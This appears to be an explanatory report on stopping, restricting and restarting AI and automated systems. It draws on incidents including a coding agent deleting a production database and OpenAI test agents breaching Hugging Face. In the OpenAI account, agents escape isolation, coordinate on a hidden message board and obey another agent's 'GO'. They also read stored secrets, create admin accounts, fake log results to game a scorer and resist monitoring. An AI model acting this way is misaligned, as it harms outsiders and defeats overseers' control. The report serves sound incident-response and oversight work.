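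PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and the backups stored with it on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jeremy Crane, blames a coding agent that ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the data with one command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane says some of his customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

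A kill switch would have been almost useless when an AI coding agent deleted a company's data, because nobody could have noticed the problem, decided to act and stopped the agent within nine seconds. Restrictions set up in advance would have helped much more. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the agent's mistake began in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and spread to the live system because the agent's access token worked there too. Railway, the cloud provider, asked for no confirmation before deleting anything and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. A narrower token, a confirmation step or a backup elsewhere would each have prevented or greatly reduced the loss.

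PocketOS at first had to rebuild what it could by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. If that is right, Railway could recover data that PocketOS couldn't. PocketOS was lucky that Crane's post attracted so much attention, and other small companies can't count on the same help.

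### Waymo leaves the freeways

A regulator can restrict part of a service and leave most of it running, as California did with Waymo's driverless taxis. On 5 November 2026 three of the company's cars drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, closed for construction. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" there.

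The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This makes sense if the fault lies in the software, since a car in Phoenix would be just as likely to misread a construction zone. Waymo's cars kept working on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, and the company continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

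Waymo had already tried to repair this fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, started installing a new version on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, but did not carry passengers on them until late July. The DMV found that cars kept entering construction zones despite these repairs. Before it lifts the restriction, it wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to such hazards.

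Taking all of Waymo's cars off the road would probably have caused more crashes. As Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports, the company calculates that over more than 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Spread over 271 million miles, that comes to:

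841 ÷ 271 = **3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles**

If a complete shutdown sent Waymo's passengers into ordinary cars, there would be about three more crashes with injuries for every million miles they travelled. Some passengers would take a train or stay at home, so the real number would be lower.

These are Waymo's own figures, but independent research also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tells Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a record built up over years may not describe today's cars.

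The figures also combine all roads, so they can't be used to judge whether the freeway pause was worthwhile. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still be unusually dangerous to a road crew working behind cones. Those workers did not choose to share the road with a driverless car, and the good record elsewhere does not protect them. The DMV's restriction removed that danger and allowed the city service, with its apparent safety benefits, to continue.

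Outsiders can sometimes restrict driverless cars much faster. New California rules let emergency officials electronically direct a company's driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This would help at a fire or a large accident, where officials know about the danger before the company does.

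### What nobody can recall

Rolling back a system does not undo some of its effects. A bank may be unable to recover a mistaken payment once the recipient has spent it. A message stays in the recipient's inbox, and the recipient may act on it before a correction arrives. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can change it, but a patient's leaked medical history stays known to anyone who has read it.

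A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. In the earlier example, staff took 100 minutes to stop the duplicate payments. If the bank had held every payment for two hours, staff could have cancelled all the duplicates. Suppliers would have received their money two hours later than usual, and few would have noticed. The group could use the same method for emails that contain personal data or promise large sums, though such a delay would make a customer-service chatbot useless.

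Published weights are the hardest thing to take back, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and sharing them even if the developer removes them from its website and asks others to do the same. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that can run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained it.

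This permanence helps deployers, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can always go back to a fixed version that no developer can change or withdraw. But the developer cannot take the model away from criminals either, and staged release helps little once the full weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers of the most advanced models to keep control of access and be careful about which partners receive the weights. In their rabies example, the company that had to shut down its model had kept its own weights secure, while the leaked model that caused the trouble stayed in use.

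## When to stop a system and who decides

Somebody has to decide when to use an off switch. An organisation can make part of that decision in advance by setting triggers, which are conditions that require a restriction or shutdown. Without triggers, the people on duty have to decide during an incident how much misbehaviour is too much, often with incomplete information and under pressure from a manager to restore the system.

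### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on a measured limit, a forbidden action, a report from outside or a loss of monitoring. The table gives an example of each for the supermarket group's payments agent.

| Trigger | Example | Works well for | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured limit | More than 50 suspected duplicate payments in an hour | Faults that change something the group already counts | Faults that leave the numbers normal |
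| Forbidden action | The agent tries to open the payroll system | Dangerous behaviour, even the first time it happens | Harmful actions nobody thought to list |
| Report from outside | Three suppliers complain in one day about missing payments | Harm that the group's own records show as a success | Harm the victims have not noticed |
| Loss of monitoring | The agent's activity log stops arriving for five minutes | Faults that also disable the alarms | False records that look complete |

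Limits based on a measurement are the easiest to automate. Under Google's error budget, for example, releases stop when the number of failed requests exceeds a set limit. But somebody has to choose the right thing to measure. OpenAI's tests of an update that made ChatGPT flatter users looked good because none of them measured flattery.

One attempt at a forbidden action is enough reason to stop the system. The best actions to forbid are those the system's ordinary work never requires, since they rarely cause false alarms. OpenAI is developing triggers of this kind for its own agents, covering attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past other companies' security controls.

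People outside the organization tend to report problems to people who can't stop the system. A supplier may be the first to notice that the agent has paid a stranger, but their email to the help desk won't help if it waits in a queue for three days. The help desk needs to know which complaints to pass on immediately, and to whom.

A risky system should stop when its monitoring fails, even if nothing else seems wrong. The cause may be a harmless network problem, but nobody can tell until logging resumes.

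### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm goes off when there is no fault, and causes a false stop if staff act on it. A missed alarm is a fault that sets off no trigger. Making a trigger more sensitive usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

Suppose the group is choosing a limit for suspected duplicate payments. As before, a false stop costs $50,000, a minor fault has an 8% chance each year, and a timely stop saves $9 million. A trigger that missed every such fault would cost the group 8% × $9 million, or $720,000 a year on average. The false-stop and miss rates below are invented.

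| Limit per hour | False stops a year | Real faults missed | Cost of false stops | Cost of missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 5% | $600,000 | $36,000 | $636,000 |
| 50 | 3 | 15% | $150,000 | $108,000 | $258,000 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 50% | $25,000 | $360,000 | $385,000 |

The limit of 50 is cheapest, but it misses three times as many faults as the limit of 20. If the group could cut the cost of a false stop to $5,000, the strictest limit would become the cheapest, at $96,000 a year compared with $123,000 for the middle one. Making stops cheaper therefore lets an organisation use more sensitive triggers.

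The group will learn its false-alarm rate within months, but its miss rate only when real faults occur, which may take years. This biases people towards loosening triggers, because they see the false alarms but not the faults that a looser limit will miss. The group could get some evidence about misses sooner by feeding invented duplicates to a test copy of the agent.

It can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. At 20 suspected duplicates an hour, for example, the software might cap each payment at $1,000 and alert a clerk, and at 50 it might pause the agent.

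### When a stop should be automatic

An automatic stop is better than a human decision when harm builds up faster than people can respond and a false stop does little damage. A person should usually decide when the evidence needs interpretation or stopping is itself dangerous. For example, a payments agent can pause with its queue intact, and most suppliers will not notice. Stopping a hospital system that doctors are using to monitor patients is more dangerous, so its software might alert a nurse and restrict only the suspect function.

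Another advantage of automatic stops is that nobody has to risk looking foolish to trigger them. A junior employee at two in the morning may hesitate to halt all the company's payments over an alarm that was false the last five times. But automatic stops respond only to conditions that people have written into the software, so staff should still be able to stop the system for reasons nobody listed.

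Many organisations will want to combine automatic shutdown with human judgement. Software can pause the system immediately, after which people decide whether to resume it, or people can have a fixed time to decide before the software stops it. OpenAI moved towards both arrangements after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop those agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both from 26 August, give the dates.

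OpenAI was training and testing the agents on isolated virtual computers. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and left their own, turning the service into a message board, which OpenAI had never intended. By 26 May agents had also got past the isolation and reached the internet. Around then an internal team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access, but the work continued.

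On 27 June a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff nevertheless decided the test did not need to stop.

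The agents kept going until their heavy use crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. The people leading the response didn't know the board existed or what the communication between agents meant. Colleagues had seen the board in late May, and the June responders had identified it, but neither warning had reached the leaders in a form they could use.

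Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face users that were already exposed online. Over the next three days, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied some private data.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not yet recognise this as an outside report about its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network.

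At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool raised another alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the cybersecurity tool, and gave themselves a new administrator account. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents. By 23 July, it had shut down the known work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another copy still in use.

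Most of the delay was in deciding to stop. If the late-May sighting counts as detection, detection took about two weeks and the decision took nearly eight more. This division is rough because the agents and the flaws they exploited changed during those weeks. Even so, 22 days passed between the June alert, when responders knew which test was responsible, and the first stops. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

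### What monitoring would have changed

OpenAI already had software that checked models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. The company used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in the incident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told *Fortune* that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

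OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it is OpenAI's own estimate, made after its researchers had used lessons from the incident to improve their monitors. A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, the responders correctly investigated an alert but let the test continue.

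METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what the agents did. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. They were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

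Ending one agent's session would have achieved little, because the others could read what it had left on the board. Responders needed to stop all the agents and remove the board.

METR also found that about 7% of the agents it studied had faked the results of some commands in their own logs. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human reviewers, and the cases METR saw were small tests. But a trigger that responds to missing logs would not have caught them, because the logs kept arriving.

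The investigators could not determine how the attack would have ended on its own. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR does not know, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI decided to stop its tests six days too late to help.

METR did not examine why OpenAI was slow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July, and METR's agreement with the company excluded OpenAI's response and safeguards. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI, although the company had little reason to invent them.

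### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August OpenAI announced a new rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This reverses the burden of proof, which in June fell on whoever wanted to stop the test. Now anyone who wants a suspicious activity to continue has to show that the alert is wrong, and if nobody can tell, the activity stops. That suits dangerous systems, where a stop can be justified even if the probability that the alert is right is far below 50%. It also protects the person on duty, who can point to the rule if the alert turns out to be false.

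The rule would probably have changed the outcome in June if the alert had counted as severe. Responders could not have called the alert false, because their investigation had confirmed it. A pause would have somewhat delayed one OpenAI evaluation. According to Forlini, experts told *Fortune* that investigating the break-in afterwards probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone.

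The benefit on 19 July is less certain. A pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the responders did not yet know that ExploitGym was behind the alert, so they would have had to guess the source or halt much other work. OpenAI is building tools that can find and stop evaluations by type of agent, task or workload, which should make a targeted pause easier. It describes the 30-minute rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, whereas the June and July alerts both came from a separate cybersecurity tool. Its planned severity levels are meant to cover security signals as well.

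OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to check it, so the full delay can reach an hour. On 11 July, agents took 86 minutes to go from preparing their first successful attack on Hugging Face to receiving confidential data. A response within an hour would have been just fast enough to prevent this, provided the monitors noticed the preparation promptly.

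The rule's main drawback is that it causes more false stops. A false stop in a research evaluation wastes computing time and annoys researchers, but no customer loses a service. False stops would do more harm in a hospital that used the same rule.

Staff can also weaken the rule without breaking it. The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so a team with a deadline might give an alert a lower grade or accept weak evidence that it is false. Someone outside the team should check a sample of the alerts it downgrades or dismisses. OpenAI has not explained what happens if a team fails to pause.

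In the earlier example of duplicate payments, staff took 85 minutes to decide whether to stop the payments agent, and the group lost $1 million. A 30-minute deadline for that decision would have cut the total exposure time to 45 minutes and the loss to $450,000. An automatic stop would have cut the loss to $150,000.

The automatic stop therefore saves another $300,000 when a fault is real, which averages $24,000 a year if the annual chance of a fault is 8%. Suppose the trigger also produces three false alarms a year, which staff could have dismissed within the half-hour. The automatic stop is worth having only if each false stop costs less than $8,000. If each one costs the original $50,000, the group should let people check first. If the agent can pause with its queue intact and a clerk can restart it in ten minutes, an automatic stop is probably better.

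### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for lesser ones. As a step towards this, it is working on a way to end an evaluation if the people it pages do not answer within a short time. This treats an unanswered page as a loss of monitoring, which seems sensible for agents that run overnight.

Internal evaluations are a good place to start using automatic shutdown, because a false stop there does relatively little harm. But automatic shutdown depends entirely on the monitor. OpenAI uses AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and these monitors may miss behaviour that no one has seen before. The agents in July worked hard to find out how their scorer judged them. Future agents could study a monitor in the same way, so people should keep looking for signs that the monitor has missed something.

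### Who should have the authority to stop a system

The operators who work with a system every day often notice trouble first. They should be able to stop it without asking permission, at least where a false stop would do tolerable harm. For the payments agent, this might mean that any clerk on the team can stop it. Clerks may still hesitate if they expect their manager to blame them for late payments, so the company has to make clear beforehand that it will not punish a reasonable false stop.

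A duty officer is one named person who is available at any hour and can stop the system when the operators are absent or disagree. The arrangement works better if the officer does not answer to the team whose deadline is at stake. The officer also needs a record of earlier warnings. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff might have judged the alert differently if they had known that colleagues had seen agents on the internet a month earlier.

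Executives can decide whether to stop a system when doing so would affect the whole business, but they are slow to reach and have their own reasons to keep it running. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* contrasts OpenAI's pause in training with Anthropic's argument, days earlier, that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were heading towards stock market listings at the time, so their executives stood to gain or lose a lot of money from such decisions. A company can let executives order a stop but not block one during the first hour.

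Orders to proceed should come through a channel that agents can't write to, so that no agent can imitate whoever holds the authority to give them. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued.

Many organisations have not settled who is answerable for their AI systems. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked more than 3,400 of these professionals who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. The most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%, but 20% did not know. Being responsible afterwards is also different from having the authority to stop the system at the time, and the responsible executive may be unavailable when the system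 needs to be stopped.

### Switches that the vendor holds

A vendor that runs a model for many customers can notice a fault that no single customer would recognise. But it knows much less about what each customer uses the model for, and a sudden stop might do more harm than the fault. If the vendor cut off the payments agent on the last day of the month, thousands of suppliers might get paid late.

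The US government treated a vendor's influence as a security risk in its dispute with Anthropic. The Department of Defense had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic refused to authorise their use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it.

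On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority found that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his responsibility. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that the military needs "full access" to models in its sensitive systems.

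The ruling may not last. A federal court in California had largely sided with Anthropic over a parallel designation, finding that it violated the company's freedom of speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain.

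The dispute started over how the military could use Claude, but the worry about influence also applies to off switches. Trump's June memorandum already tells the government to prevent companies from disabling, without its approval, AI systems that it depends on. But most vendors of hosted models can disable them, and they need that power to fix faults and block criminals.

Most deployers can specify in the contract when the developer may stop their agent. The supermarket group might let the developer cut off its agent immediately if the agent is attacking outsiders. For other faults, the developer would have to warn the group's duty officer first, and could stop the agent if nobody responded within an hour. The group would keep control in ordinary cases, and a dangerous agent would not keep running because someone missed a phone call.

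### Authority to restart

The authority to restart a system should be separate from the authority to stop it. A mistaken restart exposes people to the same fault again, whereas a mistaken stop usually wastes some time and money. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

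A second person might have asked why the agents had been communicating at all. That person should not need the system to meet a deadline or earn a bonus, and should be able to see the earlier warnings. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI had recently handled another restart more carefully. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using for long tasks and that failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. The company paused internal access and built new tests from those failures. It also added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and gave users more control, then restored only limited access.

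Requiring strict approval for every restart would make people reluctant to stop a system. A clerk who knows that restarting the payments agent takes three signatures and a week of paperwork will wait for stronger evidence before pausing it. The group could let the duty officer restart the agent without further approval when an alert proves false, and require independent approval only when the fault was real.

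### How fast organisations think they could stop

Few organisations seem ready to meet a 30-minute deadline. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. In ISACA's European results, only 21% thought they could do it within half an hour, the time OpenAI's teams have just to check an alert.

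These answers measure what respondents knew rather than how fast their systems would stop. They included auditors and privacy specialists, some of whom may not have known how fast a colleague could stop a system. That is still a problem if one of them is the first to notice an incident. The 32% may also be too optimistic, since most of them had probably never had to stop a system.

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems. *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* (Norton, 2026) reports that only 12% said their organisations regularly tested such procedures.

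## Contingency plans: fallback, communication and restart

Stopping a system often creates a new problem, because somebody still has to do its work. A contingency plan is a course of action prepared for a failure whose exact form nobody knows beforehand. It covers how the work continues while the system is off and what people must establish before turning it back on.

### Planning by effect

A contingency plan works better with instructions for each effect of a failure than for each possible cause. In the first hour, staff can usually see the effect but rarely know what caused it. There are also far fewer effects than causes, and any list of causes will be incomplete. Four effects cover most of what could go wrong with the supermarket group's payments agent.

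| Effect | Example | First move | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | It pays suppliers the wrong amounts | Pause payments and keep the queue | Correcting the same payment twice |
| Unauthorised actions | It changes a supplier's bank details without permission | Cancel its credentials | Leaving it on because it seems to be working |
| Lost service | It stops paying anyone | Switch to the fallback | Restarting it before anyone knows why it stopped |
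| Leaked data | It emails one supplier's bank details to another | Block its outgoing messages | Deleting the emails that show who received what |

A bad update, a malicious email or a corrupted order file could each make the agent pay the wrong amounts. Pausing payments is a sensible first step in all three cases, so staff can do it before they know the cause.

Lost service is the most misleading effect, because people normally respond to a crash by restarting whatever crashed. OpenAI's shared software service went down on 4 July because the agents' unauthorised activity had overloaded it. Whoever handles an outage should therefore check for the other three effects before restarting anything and, if there are several, deal with the most dangerous first.

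### The four stages

O'Brien and colleagues divide a developer's response into four stages, which they adapted from cybersecurity. A deployer can use them with few changes.

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, assigns roles and agrees fallbacks with customers who depend on the model. Its contracts should allow it to restrict the model in an emergency. They should also make exceptions to any guaranteed uptime, because a developer that owes compensation for an outage has a reason to bring a dangerous model back early.
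2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect warnings from tests, users and the news. They sort each alert into a real incident, an approved activity such as a security test, or a false alarm.
3. **Execution.** Staff judge how severe the incident is, alert the authorities and other companies where necessary, and start the fallbacks. They first contain the incident, which means stopping it from spreading, and then fix its cause.
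4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore the service, compensates customers if it needs to, and works out why its earlier precautions failed.

One of their hypothetical cases runs through all four stages. A week after its release, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power for a task. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests get unrelated answers, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. When 3% of answers draw complaints, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there was a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the prepared plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The company also holds back its older models until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

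A trigger needs checking in advance because it may take effect too late. Here, only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could complain, because software reads the rest. Even if all those people complain, a 15% failure rate produces complaints about only 1.5% of answers, so the 3% limit takes effect only when about 30% of answers are bad, at around 3 a.m.

NIST has since changed its advice on the cybersecurity practices behind these stages. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaces a 2012 guide that treated incident response as a cycle, with lessons feeding into preparation at the end. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues explain that incidents used to be relatively rare, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long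 to wait before passing on what the team has learned. In the new version, governing, identifying and protecting are continuous and support detection, response and recovery. O'Brien and colleagues' stages still fit this scheme, as long as those stages overlap.

Nelson and colleagues also recommend handling incidents by risk instead of order of arrival, and setting criteria for when recovery should begin. But all their example incidents involve an attacker. If the payments agent pays an invoice twice with its own valid credentials, the security team may see no attack and the finance team may see a software problem. The group needs to decide beforehand who is in charge of a failure like that.

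### How fast to recover, and how much to lose

Contingency planners set two targets for each function. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest outage the organisation is willing to accept. The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data it is willing to lose, measured as a length of time before the failure.

NIST's main guide to the subject, *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), is much older than AI agents, but these targets are still in use. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, launched new rules in June 2026. Its *Recovery Planning* (2026) calls for providers to define both targets and keep them under review.

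Suppose the group sets an RTO of four hours for urgent supplier payments and an RPO of 15 minutes for billing records. It therefore copies the records at least every 15 minutes. At 11:00 the agent corrupts the billing records. The last good copy dates from 10:50, so the group loses ten minutes of changes and meets its RPO. Clerks start making the urgent payments by hand at 14:30, three and a half hours after the failure, which meets the RTO.

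That RTO applies to the payments, not the agent, so the agent can stay off for another month without breaching it. A good fallback therefore gives the group time to find the fault.

The record of payments needs a stricter RPO. The agent pays about 114 invoices an hour if it works around the clock. If the group restored an hour-old copy of the record, the invoices paid in the past hour would look unpaid and the agent would pay them again. The group could avoid this by recording each payment in a second place as it happens, or by comparing the restored copy with the bank's records before payments resume.

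### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers learned that they could suddenly need a fallback. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

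Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the Thursday to express his concern.

The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

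The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

Anthropic complied but objected. The letter did not specify the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. It argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to such workarounds, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company later tested other models on the task from Amazon's report, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku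 4.5.

One official told Axios that Anthropic had known someone might get past the safeguards and had released the model anyway. Others accused the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and of dismissing Amazon's report. The White House was already worried because Anthropic had given access to Mythos to an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and said it had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access without being threatened.

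The government's concern is easier to understand because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might lead to a larger one. But the bypass that prompted the order seems to have given users nothing they could not get elsewhere, so an immediate worldwide suspension is hard to justify on that evidence alone.

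Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*) that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

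Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

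Anthropic could have complied with the letter and kept Fable 5 available to Americans if it had been able to sort its users by nationality. A selective control only works if somebody has already collected the information it depends on. Similarly, if a court ordered the group to stop its payments agent from paying suppliers in one country, the group could comply within minutes as long as its records included each supplier's country. Otherwise it might have to stop all supplier payments.

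However, a nationality check might not have kept Fable 5 online. The official told Axios that when Amodei realised the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, officials would probably have issued a broader order to a company that could comply with a narrow one.

### Choosing a fallback

Customers who relied on Fable 5 lost it without warning on a Friday evening. Those who had prepared their software to run on another Claude model could switch, because the order named only two models. If the government had suspended all of Anthropic's services, they would have needed a second vendor. A second vendor's models may also be unavailable. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was on hold at the time while OpenAI discussed its release with the government.

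The group has four main fallbacks for its payments agent.

| Fallback | Quality | Capacity | What could disable it along with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Usually close on familiar work | All invoices | A suspended account, an outage at the developer, a fault both models share |
| Model from a second vendor | Similar, after separate testing | All invoices, unless everyone else switches too | A shared cloud host, a malicious invoice that fools both models |
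| Simple rules | Good on plain invoices, useless on odd ones | About 60% of invoices | Errors in the order records |
| Staff | Best on odd invoices, but slow | About 60 invoices per clerk a day | A billing system outage, lack of practice |

The capacity figures are invented. About 2,740 invoices arrive each day. A simple program could pay those that exactly match an order from a known supplier with unchanged bank details, which would take care of 1,644. If the group has ten clerks available, they can handle another 600:

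2,740 − 1,644 − 600 = **496 unpaid invoices a day**

A suspension as long as Fable 5's would leave the group with a backlog of about 9,400 invoices. To prevent a backlog, the group would need 19 clerks instead of ten. If it cannot find that many, the plan should specify who gets paid first, such as small suppliers that could go bankrupt while they wait.

Shared causes of failure can make a second model much less useful as a fallback than it looks. Suppose each of two vendors is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each vendor's downtime comes from a cloud host they share, both are down together at least 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. Staff and simple rules do lower-quality work on many invoices, but fewer of the events that disable the main model would also disable them.

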